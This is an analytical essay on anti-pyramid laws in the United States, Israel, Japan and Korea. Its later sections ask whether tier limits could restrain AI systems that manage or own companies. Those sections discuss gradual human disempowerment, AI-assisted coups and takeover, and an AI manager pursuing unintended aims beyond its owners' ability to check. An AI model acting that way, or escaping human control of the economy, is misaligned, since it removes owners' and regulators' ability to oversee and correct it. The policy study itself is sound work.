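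Botosh nevertheless concludes that carrying out the law reduces aggregate concentration almost by definition. That conclusion is reasonable for the separation of banks and insurers from industry, which moved large businesses to new controllers. It is much less convincing for the tier limit, because many groups complied without giving up a business.

Separating banks from industrial groups has not been enough to produce strong competition in banking. Israel told the OECD in a 2025 submission that competition for medium-sized businesses was still weak and that households got worse terms on deposits than large companies. The Competition Authority has since declared the major banks a "concentration group", which lets it restrict how they behave together. The restrictions are due to begin in May 2027 and include a ban on discriminating between customers in deposit interest rates, according to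 JNS's *Israel Competition Authority declares major banks an oligopoly*. The Bank of Israel objected that the Authority had not shown that the benefits would exceed the costs.

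## Why some of these laws lasted and others were undone

In June 1935 the US Senate came within one vote of removing the break-up rule from the bill that became the 1935 Act. In December 2013 the Knesset passed the Concentration Law with no votes against it. Owners of large groups have the money and the motive to fight such laws, but in both countries a financial crisis had weakened these owners before lawmakers acted. Keeping a law in force after the crisis is a separate problem. The United States kept the 1935 Act long enough to break up its utility groups, and eventually repealed it.

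### How the 1935 Act got through Congress

Many middle-class Americans had lost their savings in utility shares and bonds, and the elections of November 1934 enlarged the Democrats' majorities in Congress. John Riggs recounts in an article for HistoryNet that in January 1935 Roosevelt and his advisers discussed attacking the utility groups either by regulating their structure or by taxing intercorporate dividends so heavily that the groups could not survive. Roosevelt chose regulation, and the dividend tax that Congress passed later that year was much milder.

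His bill would have let the SEC abolish any holding company that still controlled more than one connected utility system after 1 January 1938. Opponents called this the "death sentence". Wendell Willkie, who ran the holding company Commonwealth & Southern, told Congress that he could accept the rest of the bill, which made the industry look reasonable. Utilities also urged their shareholders to write to Congress. By the end of June, congressional offices had received more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill, according to *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018).

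The roll calls, which the database Voteview records, were close in the Senate:

| Date in 1935 | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Senate | Delete the death sentence | 44 | 45 |
| 11 June | Senate | Require a complaint and a finding of guilt against each company first | 43 | 45 |
| 11 June | Senate | Pass the bill | 56 | 32 |
| 2 July | House | Substitute the House's own version | 258 | 147 |
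| 22 August | House | Accept a compromise on break-ups | 219 | 142 |
| 24 August | House | Approve the final text | 222 | 112 |

In the first Senate vote, 28 Democrats sided with the utilities. The House was even more hostile. On 1 July it refused to restore the "death sentence" clause, which its commerce committee had removed. The House did not record how each member voted, so Roosevelt could not punish the Democrats who had voted against him.

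Ten days later the Senate set up a committee to investigate the lobbying, under Hugo Black, an Alabama Democrat who wanted to destroy the holding companies. A congressman from Pennsylvania had received more than 800 telegrams from the small town of Warren, most of them from people whose names began with letters early in the alphabet. Black's staff traced the telegrams to Associated Gas & Electric, a ten-tier pyramid, which had also paid messenger boys three cents for each signature they collected. Black found that private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams, according to the U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation*.

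The scandal embarrassed the utilities, but it did not show that all the opposition was fake. Those 15,000 telegrams equal less than 2% of the 800,000 messages, and Willkie argued that the fakes were a tiny share of shareholders' protests. Even after the scandal, House and Senate negotiators remained deadlocked into mid-August.

Roosevelt then asked a House committee chairman to hold back a popular tax bill so that Congress would have to stay in session. He also offered the compromise that became section 11, with its exception for additional systems and its limit on tiers, and the House accepted it. The scandal, the delay and the concessions all came between the House's votes in July and August, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the House's acceptance.

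Black's inquiry continued after the Act passed. From October 1935, his staff and a federal agency searched perhaps five million private telegrams, including those of journalists and members of Congress. Beito, a critic of the inquiry, calls this mass surveillance of the New Deal's opponents. Courts curbed the committee's powers in 1936.

### Keeping up the pressure until 1952

While holding companies fought the registration requirement in court, the government tried to delay the main case, hoping that conservative Supreme Court justices would retire. Two did, and Roosevelt appointed Black to one of the seats. Black took part in the 1938 ruling that upheld registration by six votes to one.

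A month after that ruling, on 29 April 1938, Roosevelt sent Congress his message on concentrated private power, which the SEC Historical Society reproduces. He warned that a democracy is not safe if private power grows stronger than the state. He reported that 0.1% of corporations owned 52% of all corporate assets in 1935. He also rejected the argument that large companies were harmless because their shares were widely held, pointing out that 0.3% of the population had received 78% of the dividends that individuals reported in 1929.

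The message came almost three years after the Act, so it can't have helped the Act pass. But it came just as break-up orders were becoming possible, and it showed the SEC and the industry that the president was still interested. In 1941 several holding companies asked the SEC to wait until they had met the rising demand for electricity from arms production. The SEC's chairman, Edward Eicher, refused, arguing that scattered ownership made the supply of power inefficient. The SEC had largely finished by 1952, when Democrats had held the presidency for nineteen years.

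The Act also weakened its opponents. It banned registered holding companies from giving money to parties and candidates, made them disclose their lobbying, and kept bankers off their boards (Melnyk and Lamb 2006, *PUHCA's Gone*). The number of registered holding companies fell from 214 to 25 in the Act's first twenty years, which left fewer to campaign for repeal.

### How Israel chose a structural limit

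In the early 2000s, Israelis admired the "tycoons" who controlled the groups. Several groups had bought newspapers and television channels, apparently to influence opinion. According to Hamdani and colleagues, attitudes changed around 2010–11. The financial crisis had put pension savings at risk because pension funds held the groups' shares and bonds. In 2011 Israelis protested against the high cost of living, and many blamed the groups that dominated mobile phone service and food retailing.

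The committee that drafted the reforms first proposed giving minority shareholders more power. One method was to require a special majority for certain decisions. Lucian Bebchuk, a co-author of the study of stock pyramids described earlier, discussed this method in a 2011 report for the committee. Suppose the family controls 51% of the votes in a company and wants it to sell a building cheaply to another family company. If the sale needs a majority of the other shareholders' votes, holders of just under a quarter of all the shares can block it. This would prevent much tunneling, but the family would still control both companies.

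In its final report, in 2012, the committee also recommended limiting tiers, explaining that it doubted governance rules would be enough. The protests can't fully explain this change, because they began before the committee published its first proposals.

The Knesset's finance committee approved the bill unanimously. In the final vote, 72 members supported it and one abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *New law makes business ‘pyramids’ history*. Nochi Dankner, the best-known tycoon, was losing control of IDB that same week, and one member of the Knesset called the law his comeuppance for having "milked" the public. The groups' debts had made them unpopular and left them with little to offer politicians. The six-year transition probably also made the law easier to accept.

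### Japan: breaking up the families but not the banks

Japan's family pyramids, the zaibatsu, controlled more than a quarter of the country's capital before the Second World War. The American occupation authorities believed they had helped cause Japanese militarism and dissolved them by decree. Officials took over shares worth more than 40% of all corporate assets, removed the groups' managers and banned holding companies. They sold most of the shares to employees and people who lived near the factories, often at low fixed prices. By 1950 individuals owned about 70% of all shares, the highest proportion ever.

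The authorities also considered breaking up the large banks, but by 1948 they were more worried about communism than about competition, and they left the banks nearly untouched. The banks soon began to buy shares in companies that borrowed from them, many of which had once belonged to the same zaibatsu. The law capped each bank's stake in a company at 10%, and later at 5%, but related financial institutions could also buy stakes. Companies bought each other's shares as well. By the mid-1950s individuals owned no larger a proportion of shares than before the war.

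Hamdani and colleagues suggest that managers who suddenly had no controlling shareholder may have needed somebody to supervise them, or may have wanted friendly shareholders to protect them from takeovers. Neither reason explains why American companies, which also came to have scattered shareholders, did not do the same. The stricter American limits on banks are a more convincing explanation, and Israel's separation of finance from industry addresses the same danger.

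The reform did achieve its first aim. The families never regained control, and the ban on holding companies lasted for fifty years.

### Korea: governance rules and growing exemptions

Korean groups had borrowed heavily before the crisis of 1997–98, and several collapsed. The government and the International Monetary Fund, which lent Korea money, responded mainly with governance reforms. These improved accounting, limited affiliates' guarantees of one another's debts and made it easier for shareholders to sue. From 2001, large companies had to fill half their board seats with independent directors.

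Korea had also tried structural rules. It had banned holding companies, restricted shareholdings between affiliates since 1986, and taxed intercorporate dividends except those from large stakes. But successive governments added exemptions and relaxed the limits on how a group could vote shares held by its financial companies, then abolished those limits in 2009. Conservative presidents were reluctant to confront the groups, and even the relatively liberal Roh Moo-hyun removed some restrictions.

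In 1999 the government lifted the ban on holding companies, hoping that groups would adopt simpler structures. It set a minimum ownership stake for each tier, rising to 100% at the fourth. This stopped the gap between the controlling owner's voting power and economic stake from growing below the third tier, but it did not limit a group's size.

The economy grew by about 170% between 2001 and 2017, before adjusting for inflation, while Samsung's assets grew by 570%. Samsung therefore became about two and a half times as large relative to the economy. In 2008 the ten largest groups had 2.2 times the assets of the next twenty, and by 2018 they had 3.7 times as much.

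Much of this growth came from the worldwide success of companies such as Samsung Electronics, which was not a failure of governance reform. The reforms also had some success in meeting their own goals. The typical affiliate's debts fell from about 80% of its assets in the mid-1990s to about 50% in the early 2000s, although companies outside the groups reduced their debts too.

### Why Congress repealed the 1935 Act

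By the 1980s the SEC itself wanted Congress to repeal the Act, since the tall utility pyramids were gone and regulators had stronger powers over accounts and prices than in 1935. In the Congressional Research Service's summary of the debate, supporters of repeal also said that the Act kept out investors who could have paid for new power lines, because anyone who bought a utility might have to give up unrelated businesses. Opponents replied that the Act prevented holding companies from using money from a monopoly's customers to finance riskier ventures.

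Congress weakened the Act several times before it repealed it:

- In 1978 it exempted the owners of certain renewable power plants and of plants that produce both heat and electricity.
- In 1992 it exempted companies that only generated power for sale to other suppliers, and utilities abroad.
- In 1996 it let registered groups buy telecommunications companies without the SEC's approval.

Lawyers found new uses for these exemptions. The British company National Grid bought a New England utility group in 2000. Its British and American utilities could not form one connected system, so it classified its British business as an exempt foreign utility.

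The SEC had also become less strict about what counted as one system. It approved the merger of American Electric Power and Central and South West, but in 2002 a federal appeals court told it to explain how the two companies met the Act's requirements for a connected system in a single region.

The Act still had some value for customers. SEC inspectors identified about $458 million in savings between 1999 and 2004, mostly by correcting how groups divided costs and tax benefits among their companies. Congress's audit office, the GAO, cautioned that customers may have received less because the SEC did not communicate its findings effectively to the state officials who set prices. The GAO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act* (2005), published in July, identified ways to strengthen enforcement. A few weeks later, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which repealed the 1935 Act effective 8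 February 2006.

A new law, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 2005, gives federal and state regulators access to a holding company's records that are relevant to its utilities' costs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity sales and transmission between states, must also approve large utility mergers. But the new law has no tier limit, no requirement that a group form a single system and no ban on unrelated businesses. The Commission described it as "primarily a 'books and records' statute".

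Roosevelt's tax on intercorporate dividends has outlived the Act, perhaps because it depends less on political enthusiasm. It raises revenue, and companies calculate it on their ordinary tax returns, so no agency has to order a break-up and defend the order in court.

### Utility ownership after the repeal

Utilities began merging into much larger groups well before the 1935 Act was repealed in 2005. Hempling (2018), in *Inconsistent with the Public Interest*, found that mergers since the mid-1980s had cut the number of independent retail electric utilities by more than half. The twenty largest investor-owned utilities raised their share of all investor-owned generating capacity from 56% in 1992 to 73% in 2000. Roseman and Richardson, two consultants at ICF International, concluded that the repeal had not changed the pace of acquisitions.

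Groups have also become more complicated. In the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ari and Scott Hempling on Electric Utility Mergers* (2025), Hempling gives the example of Baltimore Gas and Electric, once an independent local company. It became one of six utilities in Exelon, a group with about 300 other companies, and made up only 8% of the group's assets. Large, sprawling groups have returned, but they are not necessarily pyramids. A parent that owns its subsidiaries outright has no gap between control and ownership to exploit, and the dividend tax still favours that arrangement.

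The repeal mattered more for who could buy a utility. In December 2025, Canada's national pension fund and a subsidiary of the investment manager BlackRock bought the parent of Minnesota Power. *The Future of Minnesota Power* describes the sale as part of a wider shift of utilities from the stock market to private owners. That month, three US senators asked BlackRock and the private equity firm Blackstone whether they were profiting from rising electricity demand at customers' expense, according to Bloomberg Government's *BlackRock, Blackstone Pressed to Detail AI-Driven Energy Profits* (2025).

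State regulators now negotiate over matters that federal law once settled. NextEra, which owns Florida's largest utility, wants to merge with Dominion, the main utility in Virginia. Under the 1935 Act, they would have had to show that businesses so far apart formed one system or qualified for the exception. Instead, the staff of Virginia's regulator proposed 57 conditions. The companies accepted 50 but refused to give independent directors a majority on the board (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion and NextEra make final pitch on merger to Virginia regulators*). *Energy megamerger looms over Virginia, Florida* (Aton and Williams, 2026) reports that the merger could greatly increase the utilities' political influence, which was one of Roosevelt's concerns in 1935.

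Members of Congress have proposed one bill that would tighten the rules for utility holding companies and another that would loosen them, but neither would restore the tier limit. The *Keep the Lights Local Act*, a House bill of September 2025, would ban foreign companies and governments from being utility holding companies. A Senate bill would exempt from the holding company law suppliers that serve large customers off the public grid, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Senate Proposes Bill to Exempt Isolated Large Loads from Federal Regulation* (2026).

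### Pressure on the Israeli law

The Israeli law's deadlines took effect on schedule in 2017 and 2019, but officials weakened other parts of the law without a vote to repeal them. By 2020 they had not used its credit limits, and in 2017 the justice minister let IDB comply by selling a company to IDB's own controlling shareholder.

Since 2020, some people have also pushed for the laws to go further. Some officials are worried about pension managers and insurers, and a 2024 law review article proposed merger control.

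### How much four countries can prove

Hamdani and colleagues conclude that governments reduced the power of business groups when they used several measures designed for that purpose and kept them in place for years. Governance reform and ordinary antitrust law did much less.

| | Main measures | Political support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tier limit for utilities, dividend tax, limits on investment companies | Democratic presidents from 1933 to 1953 | Few groups left by 1950 |
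| Japan | Confiscated shares, banned holding companies | Faded after the occupation ended in 1952 | Families lost control, but banks and companies bought shares |
| Korea | Mainly governance rules | Varied with the president | Largest groups grew |
| Israel | Tier limit, separation of finance and industry, tighter bank lending | No votes against the law in 2013 | Fewer and smaller groups by 2019 |

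They call their lessons tentative because they compare only four countries and did not choose them at random. All four governments set out to restrain business groups, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without reform. In Canada, business groups declined for half a century without such a campaign.

The effects of the measures are also hard to separate from the effects of the politics behind them. A government with enough support to pass a tier limit probably has enough to enforce it, refuse bailouts and tighten lending. A tier limit might have had poor results in Korea too, if later presidents had filled it with exemptions as they did Korea's other structural rules. Korea also did not set out to dissolve its groups, so their continued size is a poor test of whether governance reform met its goals.

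The evidence that lasting reform requires sustained government effort is mixed. American groups took more than a decade to decline, and Korea's reversals also fit the argument. But Japan removed its controlling families within about five years, and they did not return even though no later government continued the campaign. Persistence may matter most when owners keep their shares and can wait for a friendlier government. The Japanese families could not do this because their shares had been confiscated, a step few governments could take without an occupying army.

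The case against relying on governance reform alone is stronger, because it doesn't depend on evidence from the four countries. Such reform leaves the same person in charge of the same companies, and may even help the group grow by reassuring investors.

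## Could a limit on layers of control bind AI controllers of an economy?

The laws against pyramids assume that a family or a company controls a group through shares. An AI controller may not need any. The term covers both an AI system that directs companies itself and a person or firm that directs them through AI systems. The law treats three cases differently:

- People own many companies and use AI to run them.
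- An AI system manages companies that other people own.
- An AI system owns companies, which American law does not allow at present.

The studies of the American and Israeli laws do not discuss AI. Any claim about how those laws would apply to an AI controller is therefore an inference from their wording and history, and a court might disagree with it.

AI systems already manage companies on a small scale. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent, a system that acts without routine human supervision, sets the shop's prices, chooses its stock and hires its staff, but does not own the shop.

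*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why such arrangements may spread. It argues that AI systems will come to make better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers than people do, so firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. People could lose most of their influence over the economy this way without any AI system trying to seize power.

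This pressure favours AI managers more than AI owners. In his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that a human owner can compete just as well by letting AI systems earn money for them without oversight. He expects the profits to go to people who already own capital, which would concentrate economic power among a few people without giving it to machines. If he is right, the first two cases matter most.

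### What the law says about AI owners and managers

An AI system is not a legal person in the United States, so it cannot hold shares in its own name. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have written this into law, and legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022 (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). A Kentucky bill announced in September 2026 would deny AI personhood and also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

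A corporation is a legal person, and AI Frontiers notes that the four enacted laws leave open whether a nonperson, such as an AI system, can manage one. Some bills would close this gap. House Bill 469, which the Ohio General Assembly received in 2025, would void the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity and bar AI systems from owning or controlling property. A 2026 Missouri Senate bill has a similar ban on AI managers, as did the Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* of 2025. None of these bills was in force at the start of September 2026.

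Delaware is moving in the opposite direction. Its law requires an ordinary corporation's directors to be human, and its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI system probably could not set up a limited liability company (LLC) there, because the rules assume human involvement at several points (Government Technology). But a person could set up the company and then hand it over to an AI. In 2023, John Nay, founder of the legal software firm Norm Ai, argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge (recounted in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026, Fortune).

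The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AI company, with an AI agent as its legal manager. The company would have exactly one owner, either a person or an ordinary Delaware business, and could do anything lawful except banking. A 30-month trial under state supervision would come first. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill, but it matters beyond Delaware because more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are registered there.

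### A tier limit in the Delaware draft

The draft contains a very short tier limit: an AI company may not own another AI company. The rule seems easy to avoid, because an ordinary LLC may own one:

Forbidden: AI company 1 → AI company 2

Apparently allowed: AI company 1 → ordinary LLC → AI company 2

An AI company may have any lawful purpose except banking, so it could presumably own an LLC. During the trial, the state committee that approves each applicant could refuse such a chain, but the rule itself would not stop it. Israel's law has a similar gap because it does not count most private companies as tiers.

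An AI company could presumably also hold shares in ordinary companies. Its AI agent would then vote those shares and could control a chain of companies through 51% stakes, as a family can. The draft's rules on forming and managing AI companies don't limit how many of them one AI agent may manage.

### Which rules would reach which controller

The existing rules apply unchanged to people who run their companies with AI. A family with 51% of the votes legally controls a company even if an AI system makes every decision, because the family can replace the system. A tier limit would still shorten the family's chains of companies.

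But AI could make wide groups, which a tier limit does not restrict, easier to run. Few people can supervise a hundred companies at once, but AI managers could. The owners would still have to pay for the shares. With two tiers and 51% stakes, Morck's imaginary family would need about $33 billion to control 126 companies. If AI replaces most human labour and income flows to the owners of capital, as Davidson expects, the richest owners will find that sum easier to raise. They could also buy out their outside shareholders, as Israeli groups did, or raise their stakes to 80% to escape the American dividend tax.

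If a legislature let AI systems own shares, an AI system could replace the family at the top of the chain, and a tier limit would work the same way. But some other pressures on family groups would disappear. An AI owner does not die, so estate tax would never fall due and no heirs would divide the group.

A tier limit has no effect on an AI system that manages companies without owning them:

| Rule | People who own companies and use AI | AI system that manages companies | AI system that owns companies |
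|---|---|---|---|
| Tier limit | Shortens chains of shares | No effect | Shortens chains of shares |
| Tax on intercorporate dividends | Makes stakes under 80% costlier | No effect | Makes stakes under 80% costlier |
| Separation of finance and industry | Applies | Applies only if the ban on shared executives covers AI | Applies |
| Review of infrastructure licences | Applies | Applies only if officials check who manages the applicant | Applies |

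The entries for AI owners assume that the law would treat an AI system like any other shareholder.

### Forty companies without a single tier

Suppose that forty families each own one company outright, and that each company has $1 billion of assets. All forty sign management contracts with the same firm. The firm's AI system sets their prices, chooses their suppliers and decides what they invest in, and the firm receives 2% of each company's profits. Compare this with one family that controls forty companies of the same size through two tiers of 51% stakes:

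| | Family with two tiers | Firm with forty contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Assets under its direction | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Cost of the controlling stake | $10.7 billion | Nothing |
| Smallest share of any company's profits | 26% | 2% |
| Dividends between the companies | Yes | None |
| Who can end its control of a company | Nobody outside the family | That company's owner |

The dividend tax would raise nothing from the forty companies, since none of them owns shares in another. The tier limit would not restrict them even if the law treated the firm as the controller of all forty, because they would all be in the same tier.

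The gap between control and ownership is nevertheless very wide. Under the formula of Bebchuk and colleagues, if the private benefit is worth 3% of a project, a controller who receives 2% of the profits will choose the worse project unless the better one is worth 147% more. In a chain of 51% stakes, a family's share of the profits falls that low only at the sixth tier.

The firm could also profit by moving value between its clients. If its fee were 2% of profits at one company and 10% at another, a rigged sale that moved $10 million from the first to the second would earn the firm $800,000 and cost the first company's owner $9.8 million. If the AI system pursued an aim that nobody intended, the fee might not restrain it at all, because the firm receives the money rather than the AI system.

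Unlike outside shareholders in a pyramid, each family can protect itself by canceling its contract. That may be enough as long as the family can judge the results and hire somebody else. It offers much less protection once a company has no staff left who know the business, or once the system's work has become too fast and complex for people to check, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The family could still legally dismiss its manager but couldn't tell when it should.

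The 1935 Act would have handled this example better than Israel's law does. If the forty companies had been utilities, the SEC could have held a hearing and declared the firm a holding company based on its influence alone. The firm would then have had to reduce its business to one connected system. Israeli law also defines control as the ability to direct a company, but it excludes ability that comes only from being a director or officer. An outside firm with a management contract might therefore count as a controller, but an AI system the company appointed as its own manager probably would not.

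A ban like Ohio's on AI managers would void the appointment of such a system. But each family could appoint a human manager who approved whatever the system recommended, and an official reading the company's filings would see nothing unusual.

### Whether copies of one model are one controller

Suppose each of the forty families runs its own copy of the same AI model instead of sharing a contractor. Whether their companies have one controller or forty depends on who can change the copies.

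A developer that runs the model on its own servers can alter all forty copies with one update, but it can't do so if each family has downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines. The Israeli definition of control is the ability to direct a company, even if nobody uses that ability, so a developer that hosts the copies might count as the controller of all forty companies. But the same reasoning would make a popular developer the controller of thousands of businesses it knows nothing about. The American presumption of control at 10% of the votes was also too broad, because it covered harmless investments. A narrower test would be whether the developer can make a particular company take a particular decision against its owner's instructions.

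Copies of an AI may also act alike when nobody directs them as a group. Given the same facts, they might all raise prices in the same week or vote for the same directors. Existing tests of control depend on a common superior or an agreement. Israel's law can count shareholders as one holder if they have agreed to vote together, and the 1935 Act covered control by arrangement with others. Identical copies can behave the same way without an agreement, like the Israeli pension managers who could decide a shareholder vote by independently voting the same way.

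Companies that rely on the same model are also exposed to the same mistakes. Suppose forty managers each have an independent 1% chance of a disastrous error in any year. The chance that two or more fail in the same year is about 6%, and the chance that all forty do is practically zero. If all forty companies instead depend on one model with a 1% chance of a disastrous defect, the average number of failures is the same, but all forty companies fail at once. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by the lawyer Claudio Zucca, who argues that such a defect prevents the usual pooling of risk. In his view, the developer's incentive then matters most, and developers bear only a small part of the harm under current liability rules.

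This is a good reason to regulate how much of an economy depends on one model, but a weaker reason to call the developer a controller. Forty companies that buy the same faulty accounting software could also fail together, even though the software company doesn't control them.

Copying creates a problem for laws that require a group to split. Israel's Ofer family complied with the separation of finance from industry by dividing its holdings between two relatives, who might in time develop different interests. An AI owner or manager could copy itself in minutes, and both copies would have the same training and aims. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) treat the swarm-like character of advanced AI systems as a further argument against making them legal persons.

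A legislature could instead presume that copies of one model under the same operator are a single controller, and let the operator prove otherwise. The 1935 Act used a similar presumption for control. The Delaware General Assembly's draft would presume that an AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, so an injured party would not have to prove intent.

### Rules that do not count tiers

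Other rules could apply to an AI manager if they covered everyone who directs a company, and not only its owners. Each would require officials to know different things:

| Rule | What officials would have to observe |
|---|---|
| A cap on total size | Which companies each controller directs, and their combined sales or assets |
| No control of both finance and industry | Who manages each of the largest firms on both sides |
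| Limits on combining infrastructure and media | Who manages each licence holder, and who shapes what the public reads and watches |

A cap on size would address aggregate concentration most directly. Neither country capped the size of whole groups. Israel came closest with its limit on lending to a single group, which officials never put into effect. A cap's effect would depend on which companies officials counted together. Forty companies with sales of NIS 200 million each would be small individually, but their combined sales of NIS 8 billion would exceed the NIS 6 billion at which Israel's law originally classed a group as significant.

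Zucca's work shows why adding up an owner's companies matters so much for AI. An AI company costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among a great many of them. Any threshold that applies to each company separately then becomes ineffective. The Delaware draft is vulnerable to this because it requires each AI company to have a minimum amount of capital, although the Secretary of State would choose the amount.

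Enforcing the separation of finance from industry takes much less information. Israel's ban on shared directors and executives is the closest existing rule to a limit on AI managers, because it applies regardless of who owns the companies. If the ban were extended to AI systems and the firms that operate them, it would stop one system from managing both a bank and the manufacturers that compete with the bank's borrowers. In September 2019 the Israeli lists contained 21 non-financial groups and 18 financial ones, few enough for officials to ask each group who or what makes its decisions.

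The Delaware draft keeps AI companies out of banking for a similar purpose, but it would not stop an ordinary bank from using the same AI agent that manages an industrial company.

Limits on infrastructure and media have an advantage because companies need a licence from the state, and officials can withhold a decision until the applicant discloses which AI system manages it and what else that system manages. Media influence would be harder to define. Israel's Concentration Committee made the Idan Ofer group sell its television stake before the group could expand in electricity, but a firm whose AI system answers millions of people's questions about the news may have comparable influence without owning a broadcaster.

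Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements that would help with all three rules, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Neither figure routinely appears in public accounts, and companies would have reasons to understate both. Officials could easily verify that a human signed a decision, but they would also need to know how often that human refuses to sign.

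### Enforcement against a controller that can grow quickly

The American and Israeli governments could act slowly because the groups' owners had run short of money and could not expand much in the meantime. The SEC took until 1952 to finish reorganising the utility groups, and Israel gave its groups six years. An AI controller might not face that constraint. If it doubled the assets under its direction every year, it would direct 64 times as much by the end of a six-year transition. Nobody knows whether any controller will grow that fast, but legislators who set long deadlines would be relying on slower growth.

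Officials could also have better tools than the SEC had. The Delaware draft would require the AI agent to keep a signed record of every action, and the owner to be able to shut the agent down. If the official in charge had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was about to, the official could immediately suspend its participation and order it to dissolve. The SEC spent years in hearings to establish who directed the utility groups. A complete log of an AI manager's decisions might settle such a question in days, if officials could read the log and trust it.

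The same draft shows how a regulator can come to depend on the companies it supervises. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The official who would run the trial wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm that is building it, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Many of the records would be exempt from public disclosure. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has called the owners' protection from liability too generous.

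Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They fear that a government would need its citizens much less if it drew most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI systems in its army and offices. They compare such a government to oil states, whose rulers can ignore people they do not tax. Using this kind of government to restrain AI controllers would make everyone more dependent on an institution that was becoming less accountable.

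Davidson agrees that power could pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but doubts that these people would also lose control if their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted. Enforcement would then depend on whether this small group wanted to limit its own power. Roosevelt had the support of millions of angry savers and needed their votes. A government that no longer needed the public's labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to a similar protest.

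### The case that early limits could last

Limits on AI controllers may be easiest to pass before such controllers exist. The Senate came within one vote of removing the break-up rule from the 1935 Act because the utility groups still had the money to fight it. AI systems own no shares today, and no existing fortune depends on their right to own any. This may help explain the 94 to 2 vote in Oklahoma, although many sponsors of these bills have religious motives and are not thinking about aggregate concentration.

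An early limit could also keep its opponents from becoming strong, much as the 1935 Act reduced the number of holding companies that might have campaigned for its repeal. A ban that took effect before any AI system owned property would dispossess nobody, so no court would have to decide what compensation was due.

Public resistance might help keep the limits in force. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI as its effects become visible, and he lists path dependence among the forces that could change its course. Once lawyers, banks and share registries have built their procedures around human owners, changing the rule would be costly. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes the personhood bans, does so partly because such laws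 are difficult to undo.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. By that reasoning, a ban on AI ownership should last if Davidson is right that human owners who employ AI managers can compete just as well as AI owners, because the ban would then sacrifice almost no value.

### The case that they could not

A limit on layers of control may last because firms can comply without changing much. It would leave the forty companies and their common manager unchanged. A limit on AI management would matter much more, and firms would have far more to gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate authority to AI systems whatever the law requires, and they see limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps.

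Competition between governments adds to the pressure. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without a legal route in the United States, AI-run businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have a stake in this argument, but states do compete for companies. The state where an American company is registered generally governs its internal affairs, so an Ohio ban on AI managers might not bind a Delaware company that does business in Ohio. Congress could set one rule nationwide. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that his inquiry into the plan could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. A federal law would still not bind other countries, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the economies that give AI the most control might become the most powerful.

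The history of pyramid laws also gives reasons to doubt that such a limit would bind AI controllers. Congress added exemptions to the 1935 Act for almost thirty years before repealing it, and Korean governments relaxed their structural rules one at a time. Each exemption had a plausible economic purpose. A restriction on AI would face requests for exemptions from every industry in which AI managers raised profits.

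Davidson raises a different objection, that lawmakers may not need to act early. If people lose influence gradually, they can watch it happen, understand it better than anyone can now, and use AI to help them respond. A law written too soon may also have the wrong target. For example, a legislature might ban long chains of AI companies today and find in ten years that the dangerous controllers had never used them.

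His argument works better for mistakes that stay reversible than for concentrated power. Davidson thinks that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, since those behind it will resist. The gradual enrichment of a few owners is an intermediate case, because it would happen in plain view but would give those owners the means to block a remedy, as some Israeli groups apparently tried to do when they bought newspapers. That favours acting early against concentrated control of companies, whether by a person or a machine, and having rules that cover managers as well as owners.

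Lawmakers could begin with disclosure, which requires firms to give up little and so gives them little reason to evade it. The 1935 Act required holding companies to register more than two years before the SEC was to start ordering break-ups. A similar register for AI would list which system manages each large company, who operates it and who can change it. Hoel and Aguirre include registration among their recommendations, along with control by human beings. A register would not limit anybody's power, but officials would need the information in it to enforce a cap on size or a ban on managing both banks and industry. Companies could supply that information more easily now than after thousands of firms had handed over their management to AI.
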